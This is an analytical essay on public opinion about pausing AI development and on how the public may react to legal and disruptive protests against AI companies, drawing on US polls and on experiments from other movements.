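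Surveying more people about the same three causes would not help separate the influences. They also tend to occur together, because organisers choose tactics and targets with the public in mind. A group with a popular demand may see no need to block roads, or may feel confident enough to do so. Protest can also change public support, so it is hard to tell whether a cause succeeded because it was already popular or became popular because of its protests.

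### An experiment with many demands

A better experiment would use dozens of demands instead of three movements. Researchers could pick 40, with public support ranging from about 10% to 90%, including some popular ones that are obscure and some unpopular ones that are well known. Several should come from the same movement, such as a ban on cages and a ban on slaughterhouses, so that popularity varies while the general subject stays the same.

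Participants would give their opinion of a demand some weeks before the experiment. For each demand, they would then be randomly assigned to read about the demand alone, a legal march for it or a blockade for it. Every blockade would last the same length of time and obstruct an organisation that could grant the demand. Afterwards, participants would report their support for the demand, how important they thought the issue was and whether they would help a moderate group.

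The researchers could then estimate

effect of the blockade = *b* + *dS* + *eP* + *fK*

where *S* is one person's prior sympathy, *P* is public support for the demand and *K* is its salience. If *d* is positive and *e* is zero, sympathisers react better than opponents, and popular causes benefit only because they have more sympathisers. If *e* is positive, a popular demand has an advantage even among people with the same prior sympathy. The existing studies mostly estimate something like *d*, and the claim about causes depends on both.

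The experiment's ability to detect a difference would depend more on the number of demands than on the number of participants. Suppose each demand had 200 answers from people who read about the blockade and 200 from people who read only about the demand, and that the blockade's true effect varied between demands by 0.1 standard deviations for reasons unrelated to their popularity. With 40 demands spread evenly from 10% to 90% support, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference in effect of 0.22 standard deviations between the least and most popular demands. That would take 16,000 answers, or 4,000 people if each judged four demands. Including the legal march would raise the total to 24,000 answers, or 6,000 people.

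Popular demands would still differ from unpopular ones in ways that researchers could not randomize. They may cost less or have weaker opponents. A second experiment could keep the demand the same and change only what people believe about its popularity. Polls on a slaughterhouse ban make this possible without deception, because 43% of Americans supported a ban in a simple survey and 16% did after reading arguments on both sides. Researchers could tell some participants about the first poll and others about the second, explain how each was done, and then describe the same blockade to everyone. If the blockade did more harm among those told the lower figure, beliefs about public opinion would be part of the reason.

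Neither experiment would show whether governments change their policies. To learn that, researchers would need records of many campaigns, including failed ones, with polls from before the protests began. They would also need to know why each group chose its tactics, since a movement that turns to blockades after years of failure may have had poor prospects whatever tactics it used.

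## What polls on pausing AI measure

Supporters of a pause in AI development can cite majorities in several American polls. If a popular goal protects a movement from backlash, those majorities should matter to activists who use radical tactics against AI companies. But polls on climate change and animals show much more support for broad principles than for particular demands, and polls on AI cover several different goals. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want stricter safety tests and still oppose a halt.

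### The main polls

Five surveys from 2025 and 2026 cover most of the range. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey that the polling firm Verasight sponsored itself. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the AI Policy Institute's own poll on regulation.

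According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the polling firm Data for Progress asked voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago.

| Pollster or sponsor | Date | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
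|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against, 17% not sure |
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | An immediate pause until there is proof of safety | Just under two-thirds for |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% standards, 21% ban, 13% not sure |
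| Data for Progress | September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast |

The Future of Life Institute's survey also contains a 64% figure that combines the 30% who said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with the 34% who would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. This figure does not measure support for a pause. The survey defined superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks.

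### Four different goals

The AP-NORC question was about speed, so people could answer "too fast" without wanting AI development to stop, and many probably did. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A year earlier, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025).

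Regulating AI is a separate goal from pausing it, because rules on testing or security can apply while development continues at full speed. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year before. Only 13% thought it was doing enough. The AI Policy Institute found that 71% supported requiring companies to test models for safety before releasing them, and 13% opposed it.

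A conditional pause stops some kinds of development until a condition is met, and the polls describe different conditions. Verasight's pause would end once stronger regulations were in place, which Congress could do by passing a law. The Sanders-Casar bill would halt advanced AI until a new federal body had set safety rules. The Future of Life Institute's pause would last until there was proof of safety. Researchers disagree on what would count as proof, so that pause could last for decades.

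Unlike a pause, a permanent ban would never be lifted, and the only direct measure of support for one in these polls is the 30% who said that superhuman AI should never exist. Data for Progress found 68% support for a bill that includes a permanent ban on superintelligence, but it asked about the ban and a temporary pause together. Respondents who liked the pause but had doubts about the ban could only accept or reject both. The 68% therefore shows that most respondents support the bill with the ban included, but it doesn't show that two-thirds of voters want a permanent ban.

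In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, the Future of Life Institute sees "a clear disconnect" between what leading AI companies aim for and what the public wants. That fairly describes attitudes to racing ahead without safeguards, but slightly more people would accept superhuman AI under strict conditions than would rule it out for good.

### Choosing between a pause and rules

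Most polls ask about one policy at a time, so a person can support a pause without preferring it to anything else. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between policies. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a ban on AI more powerful than today's and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban. If everyone answered both questions, at least 42% of the sample chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over safety standards.

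This policy, which the institute calls an "outright ban", is a conditional pause because it would end once research had proved the more powerful systems safe. The pause would be broad, covering every model more powerful than those already on the market. The result is therefore evidence about support for a pause, and it is much less favourable than Verasight's 67%.

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. At least 48% of respondents both agreed with that statement and preferred standards to the ban. Those answers can be consistent, because a voter might accept somewhat better models under strict rules but want companies to stop before they reach superhuman ones. The 82% may be too high, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them.

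The Future of Life Institute's survey had similar results. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so more than a third must have supported both. At least three kinds of regulation had more support than the pause. The pause did better among people with low incomes and people who knew little about AI, for whom it came second.

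Support for banning data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI, also depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of respondents would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no rules on its AI. Support fell to 38% when the alternative came with safety rules and protections for workers.

### Balanced wording and undecided people

Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed a pause but did not mention experts who disagreed, which may have raised support. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans a more neutral question, telling them that some technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause and giving the opposing view of others. It estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it, compared with 58–61% support in YouGov's polls. The more balanced wording may not explain the whole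 gap, since one of YouGov's versions also briefly stated the opposing view and still found 60% support.

The Future of Life Institute's survey is a better recent test of balanced wording. Respondents read that supporters expected enormous benefits from superhuman AI and that critics warned of extreme risks, and most still supported a pause. However, they also rated a list of benefits and dangers, including human extinction. The order of the published results suggests they did this before the question about a pause, and if so, it could have pushed their answers in either direction.

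Support for regulation falls somewhat when pollsters mention the case against it, but remains high. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an August 2026 survey in which 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

The majorities for a pause or for slower development do not depend on how undecided people would answer. In Verasight's survey, supporters of a pause would still have outnumbered opponents two to one even if everyone who was unsure had opposed it. The table shows three polls on the pace of AI, with figures from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which covers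 the AP-NORC poll.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Blue Rose Research, early 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three answers, yet the share who said "too fast" was about the same as in Pew's poll, where 16% were unsure. The majority therefore does not seem to come from pressing people for an answer. The share was 71% in a May 2026 survey by the *Economist* and YouGov, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and half in a September poll of registered voters. Results vary so much between pollsters that these figures cannot show whether opinion shifted during the year.

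A neutral option can make more difference when people have to judge a concrete proposal. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from about the same time, 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. By contrast, more than half of respondents supported a pause in two polls that offered a neutral option. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey, and a bare majority supported a pause in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, with 20% neutral.

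### The cost of falling behind China

Most voters choose caution on AI even when pollsters mention the risk of falling behind China, which opponents of strict AI laws often raise. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

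Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 poll in which the firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping America's lead. A majority chose stricter rules. Even among Republicans, more people supported regulation on those terms than opposed it.

These voters do care about the lead. In an earlier Change Research survey, a majority wanted the United States to stay ahead and to slow China's progress, and Gallup likewise found that Americans favour both national progress in AI and rules on safety. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% said it was somewhat important and 22% said it mattered little or not at all. More people thought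 China was ahead (36%) than thought the United States was (12%). A warning about losing the lead may be less persuasive to people who think the United States has already lost it.

None of these questions was about a pause, which would probably set American companies back more than regulation does. Companies can keep improving their models under stricter rules, but during a pause they would have to stop while Chinese companies continued, unless the two governments reached an agreement. Voters who accept the risk of falling behind for the sake of safety rules might not accept it for a complete halt, and pollsters have not yet clearly asked them about that choice.

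### Party differences

Majorities of both parties want AI to slow down and want more rules for it, but the gap between the parties varies a great deal by question.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% |
| Support the Sanders-Casar bill (Data for Progress) | 72% | 63% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it (AI Policy Institute) | 84% | 83% |
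| Mandatory standards instead of no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 82% | 77% |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center) | 34% | 54% |

The AI Policy Institute calls the partisan differences negligible, which is true of its own questions, but most of those describe safeguards that few people would object to. The AP-NORC poll found a much larger partisan gap of 22 points. Its margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample and must be wider for Republicans alone, so it is not certain that most Republicans think AI is developing too fast.

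The gap could grow if party leaders take clearer sides. Fortune reports that President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because of concerns about China. Republicans who now support a pause might change their minds if Trump campaigned against it, much as Conservative voters in Britain followed their government on oil and gas licences.

So far, neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Trump's influence over Republicans may be weaker on AI than on other subjects, since only 31% of adults approve of his handling of it.

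### A low priority for voters

Most voters care more about other issues than about AI. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that AI came last of 13 issues in a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat, launched the organisation that commissioned the poll. That organisation had no obvious reason to want AI to rank so low, which makes the result more believable.

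Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues early in 2026, though it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. The two rankings used different lists, so we can't tell from them whether AI has moved up since. Other polls suggest that feelings about AI are getting stronger. The share of Americans who told Rutgers that AI made them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in a year.

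Verasight also found that 36% of respondents strongly supported a pause and 5% strongly opposed one. But people can strongly favour a policy when a pollster brings it up and never think about it when voting. A politician could ignore the 67% in favour at little risk if most of them chose their candidate on prices or healthcare.

### Why AI has not polarised voters

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether political messages about AI would divide the public. In October and November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read one of three versions of a statement by an invented politician, and a control group read nothing. The politician promised new jobs and higher productivity in the optimistic version, warned of job losses and worse working conditions in the pessimistic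 one, and described both possibilities in the balanced one.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements.

| Statement | Change in support for intervention | Change in willingness to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
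| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The statements moved that figure in the expected directions, but none made people more willing to sign a petition.

The statements also tended to weaken people's existing views. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists. Among people willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements shifted some support to the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties avoid AI because they can't expect a strong message about it to mobilize one side, as they can on most divisive issues, and because nobody yet knows which voters will gain from AI and which will lose.

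The experiment helps explain why the parties had not divided over AI by 2024, but it is weak evidence about the future. The invented politician had no party, so Republicans and Democrats had no reason to take opposite sides. The statements were about jobs and automation and did not mention a pause or the danger of losing control of AI. When the researchers resurveyed 2,991 of the participants about two months later, they could no longer detect any effect of the statements on policy views.

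Politicising AI reduced its potential to mobilise people, as the paper's subtitle says, when the statement was optimistic or balanced. The pessimistic statement, which is the closest to what critics of AI companies say, had no significant effect either way.

About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% of all participants signed when they received a link at the end. Supporting a policy in a survey takes little effort, and the same drop may well occur among people who tell pollsters they want a pause.

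### Opinions formed on the spot

In 2023 Rethink Priorities warned that polls on AI policy might record "pseudo-opinions", opinions people form only because someone has asked, because the subject was complicated and new to most people. It estimated that 72% of Americans worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. Many people who supported a pause had probably never considered one before being polled.

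The objection that poll respondents are guessing is weaker now, at least for general attitudes. More people have used AI themselves. In March 2026, 51% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had used it to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier. Different pollsters have also found majorities for slower development and more regulation, both by phone and online. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who knew more about what AI can do were more likely to support strong regulation, which would be unexpected if supporters were guessing.

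Other results suggest that many people do not yet hold firm opinions. When Blue Rose Research asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. On a similar question about AI's future development, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 39% of the people who knew least about AI supported unrestricted development. An immediate pause was the second most popular approach in that group, and some people may have backed both.

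Polls conflict on which generation is more worried about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried about the pace of development than people over 60. The questions differed, but firm opinions would probably produce a more consistent age pattern.

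Nobody has properly tested whether the 2023 warning applies to an AI pause. A good test would give people arguments on both sides, ask them to explain their choice and question them again some months later. A ban on slaughterhouses had far less support in a poll that took the first two steps than in a simpler one. Support for a pause would probably not fall that far, since a pause would require most people to give up much less than meat, but it could easily fall below half.

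### Popular and contested goals

Slower AI development and stricter regulation are popular among Americans. The evidence is strong because it includes polls by Pew, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac, which used random sampling and had no stake in the result. Both remain popular when people can say they are unsure, and a majority still supports regulation when told about the cost. The main doubt is whether Republicans will continue to agree.

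A conditional pause is popular when pollsters present it by itself, especially if it covers only AI that would surpass humans. A pause on anything more powerful than today's models is contested, because most voters prefer mandatory standards when asked to choose between the two. Both judgements are less certain than those about slowing down and regulation, because that choice comes from a single poll of volunteers from online panels, and no pollster has asked people to choose between mandatory standards and a pause limited to superhuman AI.

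A permanent ban on superhuman AI is contested, and only 30% clearly supported one in 2025. That figure is more than a year old, and support may have risen since, as AI has advanced quickly. Support for the Sanders-Casar bill at least shows that many voters will tolerate a permanent ban as part of a larger package.

All of these judgements apply to the United States. Battiston and colleagues found similar demand for political intervention in Germany and Italy, but they did not ask about a pause there. Even within the United States, two groups protesting outside the same AI company could start with very different levels of support, depending on what they demand. About 70% of voters already support requiring safety tests before companies release new models, while only 30% may support a permanent ban on superhuman AI.

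## Public reaction to protest against AI companies

Most protest against AI companies is small and legal. Since early 2025, a few activists have blocked office doors and others have gone on hunger strike. In April 2026, a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Very little is known about how the public has reacted, so predictions depend mostly on evidence from other movements.

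### Rallies, blockades and hunger strikes

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023 to halt what the group calls dangerous frontier AI. It organises rallies and petitions and forbids members to break the law. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes how a more radical group split off. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, expelled them, and they founded Stop AI in 2024.

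Protests in 2026 made quite different demands:

| Protest | Tactic | Main demand or complaint |
|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | Legal march | A pause in AI development |
| 50 American cities, 20 October | Walkout and rallies | A freeze while the public and Congress set rules |
| Anthropic's San Francisco offices, 19 November | Rally, then a blockade of the front doors | A ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors) |
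| Nasdaq, New York, 19 November | Attempted blockade of the front door | The risk to pension savings, and military uses of AI |
| Anthropic's San Francisco offices, from 23 November | Hunger strike | An end to recursive self-improvement and to all AI training by the company |

The rallies have drawn few people. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a participant's account of the London march, mentions thousands of marchers, but *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum essay, puts the figure at around 300. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices in October.

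On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting on the pavement a few feet away, and cited them when they refused to move. A jury later convicted one of them, 68-year-old Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict sent "a resounding message". The verdict does not show what the jurors thought of the cause, because they had to decide whether Kaufmyn broke the law.

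More than 100 people rallied outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that they included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September. Most of the crowd had left by the time police handcuffed four people for blocking the doors. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that Reichstadter was one of the four and that police planned to release them all with a ticket and a court date. Stop AI says it removed Reichstadter from the group in 2025, though its members were also at the protest.

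*Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) describes at least four more arrests in New York that day. The activists argued that ordinary people's pension funds would bear the losses if AI shares crashed. Someone could agree with that argument without having an opinion about a pause.

Reichstadter had also gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic in 2025, and Michael Trazzi did the same for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices that year. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that the latest hunger striker, 22-year-old Elliot Callender, reached a tenth day on 2 December 2026. Callender also wants Anthropic to put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). None of the main polls on pausing AI asked about recursive self-improvement. A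 demand that one company give up its whole business is probably much less popular than a general pause.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

No protest group organised the violent attack on Altman's home. According to federal charges, a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at the house on 10 April 2026 and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was injured, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The suspect has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Ellis, Elinson and Li's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026).

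PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and say the suspect was never a member, though he had used both groups' public forums. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that he posted 34 messages over about two years and that moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting after receiving a firm "yes".

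The groups say the suspect was not part of their movement, which would mean he was not part of its radical flank. The public may still associate him with it, and some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring the violence. Stop AI was also in a weak position to dispute the link. Five months earlier, callers had warned police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and the company told its staff there to shelter in place. Kirchner then disappeared. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

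Researchers disagree about how much responsibility these groups bear. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic warnings can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, cautioned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology.

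### No direct test of the tactics

Nobody appears to have published an experiment or poll on how blockades, hunger strikes or the April attack affect support for pausing AI. Social Change Lab wrote in a funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that "virtually no empirical research exists" on mobilising people around AI governance.

In its own trial, in March 2026, the organisation compared topics instead of tactics. It had 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports index scores of 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses and 14 for human extinction. The scores seem to show how the harms compare with each other, not the percentage of people who would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with around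 3% in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues.

The other available evidence is indirect. *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a generational divide in what people wrote, but people who post about an attack are not a representative sample. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reports that in three polls from late 2025, between 79% and 91% of Americans opposed political violence. Most people therefore probably disapproved of the attack, but they may not have changed their minds about a pause.

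A planned protest is easier to study than an attack because researchers can survey people beforehand. Using surveys like those in *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss*, researchers could have asked people around the time of Anthropic's stock market listing whether they had heard about the arrests and whether they could tell Stop AI from PauseAI.

### A poll question from before and after the attack

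One poll question allows a comparison of opinion before and after the April 2026 attack, though it is not about a pause. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) asked Americans whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac repeated the question shortly before the attack and again more than five months after it.

| Results published | More harm than good | More good than harm |
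|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | 44% | 38% |
| 30 March 2026 | 55% | 34% |
| 30 September 2026 | 53% | 34% |

The share expecting harm might have fallen if the attack had turned people against AI's critics. It did fall by 2 points, but that could easily be chance. EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026) gives a margin of error of 3.3 points for the March poll. If the September poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points.

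Even a much larger fall would not have shown why opinion had changed, because other events happened around the time of the attack or soon after it. A few days before the attack, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Coxon's resignation and a series of warnings about rogue AI agents came before the September poll and may have pushed opinion the other way.

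The attack could still have had an effect, despite the small change. If a third of Americans remembered the attack, and it reduced the share of them who expected harm from AI by 6 points, the national figure would fall by 2 points, as it did, and nobody could distinguish that fall from chance.

The conclusion also depends on assumptions about what would have happened without the attack. The share expecting harm rose by 11 points between the first two polls. At that pace it would have reached about 61% by September, 8 points above the actual figure. This could mean that the attack stopped AI's critics from gaining more ground, but the rise may have been about to level off anyway, and two earlier polls are too few to establish a trend. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also found more people than in past years saying that AI does more harm than good, but a yearly survey cannot show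 precisely enough when opinion changed.

A better test would question the same people before and after an event and ask what they had heard about it. The survey behind Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) retained 93% of its respondents between early 2026 and that summer, so its data could show how individuals' views changed. Even then, people who follow the news closely may differ from everyone else, as they did in the M25 survey.

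The poll question should also be closer to what the protesters want. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll asked what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% said they should slow down. If Quinnipiac repeats that question, there will be results from before and after the November arrests.

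### The debate among activists

Activists who favour disruption say that companies can ignore polite protest. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Trazzi said that a small, brief PauseAI protest had left him frustrated, and that activists put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". He thinks much of the public already supports regulation that policy does not yet reflect, and needs to hear that it can press its representatives to act.

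Organisers also argue that peaceful protest prevents violence by giving frightened people something else to do. PauseAI warns that without organised movements, desperate individuals would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made a similar argument after the April attack. The argument is plausible but hard to test. The suspect had found both groups and encountered their rules against violence, and allegedly attacked anyway, but nobody can count the people such groups have held back.

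The main objection to protest within AI safety is guilt by association. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, worries that a popular movement would link serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". That could undermine AI safety advocates, who have mostly worked from inside companies, governments and think tanks, where they need people to take them seriously. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that a radical flank can tarnish a whole movement, particularly if people turn violent. But she also credits Insulate Britain with raising the profile of home insulation.

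Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* also argues that most people who support AI regulation do so for reasons other than the dangers that worry safety researchers. If so, a mass movement might end up demanding something else. The Social Change Lab trial supports this to some extent, since environmental harms increased people's willingness to act far more than extinction did. The New York protest, which was about pensions and war, is an example of what Leicht fears.

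PauseAI US wants a mass movement that stays within the law. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, says that a pause is broadly popular and that the group's job is to turn that popularity into action. He also wants to avoid the party divide that developed over climate change in the US. De Simone and Trazzi both start from the public's existing support but draw different lessons from it. Annoying people would do little harm if that support is firm, but a few unpopular stunts could squander it if it is shallow.

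### Predictions from other causes

**Most people will probably disapprove of blockades at AI companies.** Joly and colleagues found that most people disapproved when climate activists blocked a street in Germany. Disapproval could be milder for AI, because 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to a Quinnipiac University poll, and because a chained office door delays employees instead of commuters. But in Nylund's experiments on climate protest, the choice of target made no difference.

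**A blockade for stricter AI safety rules will probably do little harm to support for those rules.** This prediction also rests on the finding by Joly and colleagues that the activists' demands lost no support. It is less certain because the larger French experiment found a backfire, and because opinions on AI are newer than opinions on climate change and may be easier to shift.

**Disruption in support of ending all AI training is more likely to backfire, at least at first.** The closest evidence comes from the Grand National protest, after which Rogers and colleagues found a backlash that later faded. The backlash could be smaller for AI because activists target the companies that train the models. Most people would also have less to give up, since they could keep using existing models.

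**Protest may make AI more salient, but only briefly.** In Vandeweerdt's trial, news articles about disruptive protest made the environment more salient, but the gain in salience after the Grand National protest did not last. AI ranks low among voters' concerns, so it has much room to rise. But few Americans may see a report about two dozen people outside an office, and the November protesters also had to compete for attention with the stock market listing itself.

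**Stop AI will probably help PauseAI less than Just Stop Oil seemed to help Friends of the Earth.** This prediction rests on the M25 survey and Social Change Lab's suggestion that radical flanks help most in large movements with distinct factions. The AI groups are small, have similar names and share some history. Social Change Lab's article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes resistance to AI as scattered and local, which gives the public even less chance to learn to tell the groups apart. People who cannot may blame PauseAI for a blockade it opposed.

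**Further violence would probably reduce sympathy for the movement, mostly among people with weak views.** The Barcelona study suggests this, since core supporters of the 15M reacted least to the riots. The April attack probably reduced sympathy less than those riots did, because it was a single attack rather than several nights of rioting and both AI groups quickly disowned the suspect. Repeated attacks, or one by a group member, would be closer to the Barcelona case. But many Americans who support a pause may be only weakly committed to it, in which case the movement has fewer steady supporters than the 15M had.

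**Blockades on the current scale are unlikely to persuade opponents to accept a concession.** Under Shuman and colleagues' theory of constructive disruption, opponents accept a concession to end the disruption. Stop AI's blockades have lasted hours and inconvenienced very few people. An American who opposes a pause in AI development loses nothing while activists sit outside OpenAI, and so has no reason to accept a concession. A long strike by AI companies' employees would fit the theory better.

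**If Republicans and Democrats take opposite sides on AI, protest may divide the public more.** Mayrhofer and colleagues found such a split among German newspaper readers, but the issue had already divided left and right. Majorities of both American parties want AI development to slow down, so for now a blockade is less likely to split people along party lines.

Research on other causes gives little basis for predicting reactions to hunger strikes. The experiments mostly compare marches with blockades, vandalism and riots, which disrupt or harm other people, while a hunger strike mainly harms the striker. Callender's protest might win sympathy from people who would resent a blockade, or it might strike them as fanatical. A fairly inexpensive survey experiment could test this by presenting the same demand to different groups of respondents, paired with a rally, a blockade or a hunger strike.
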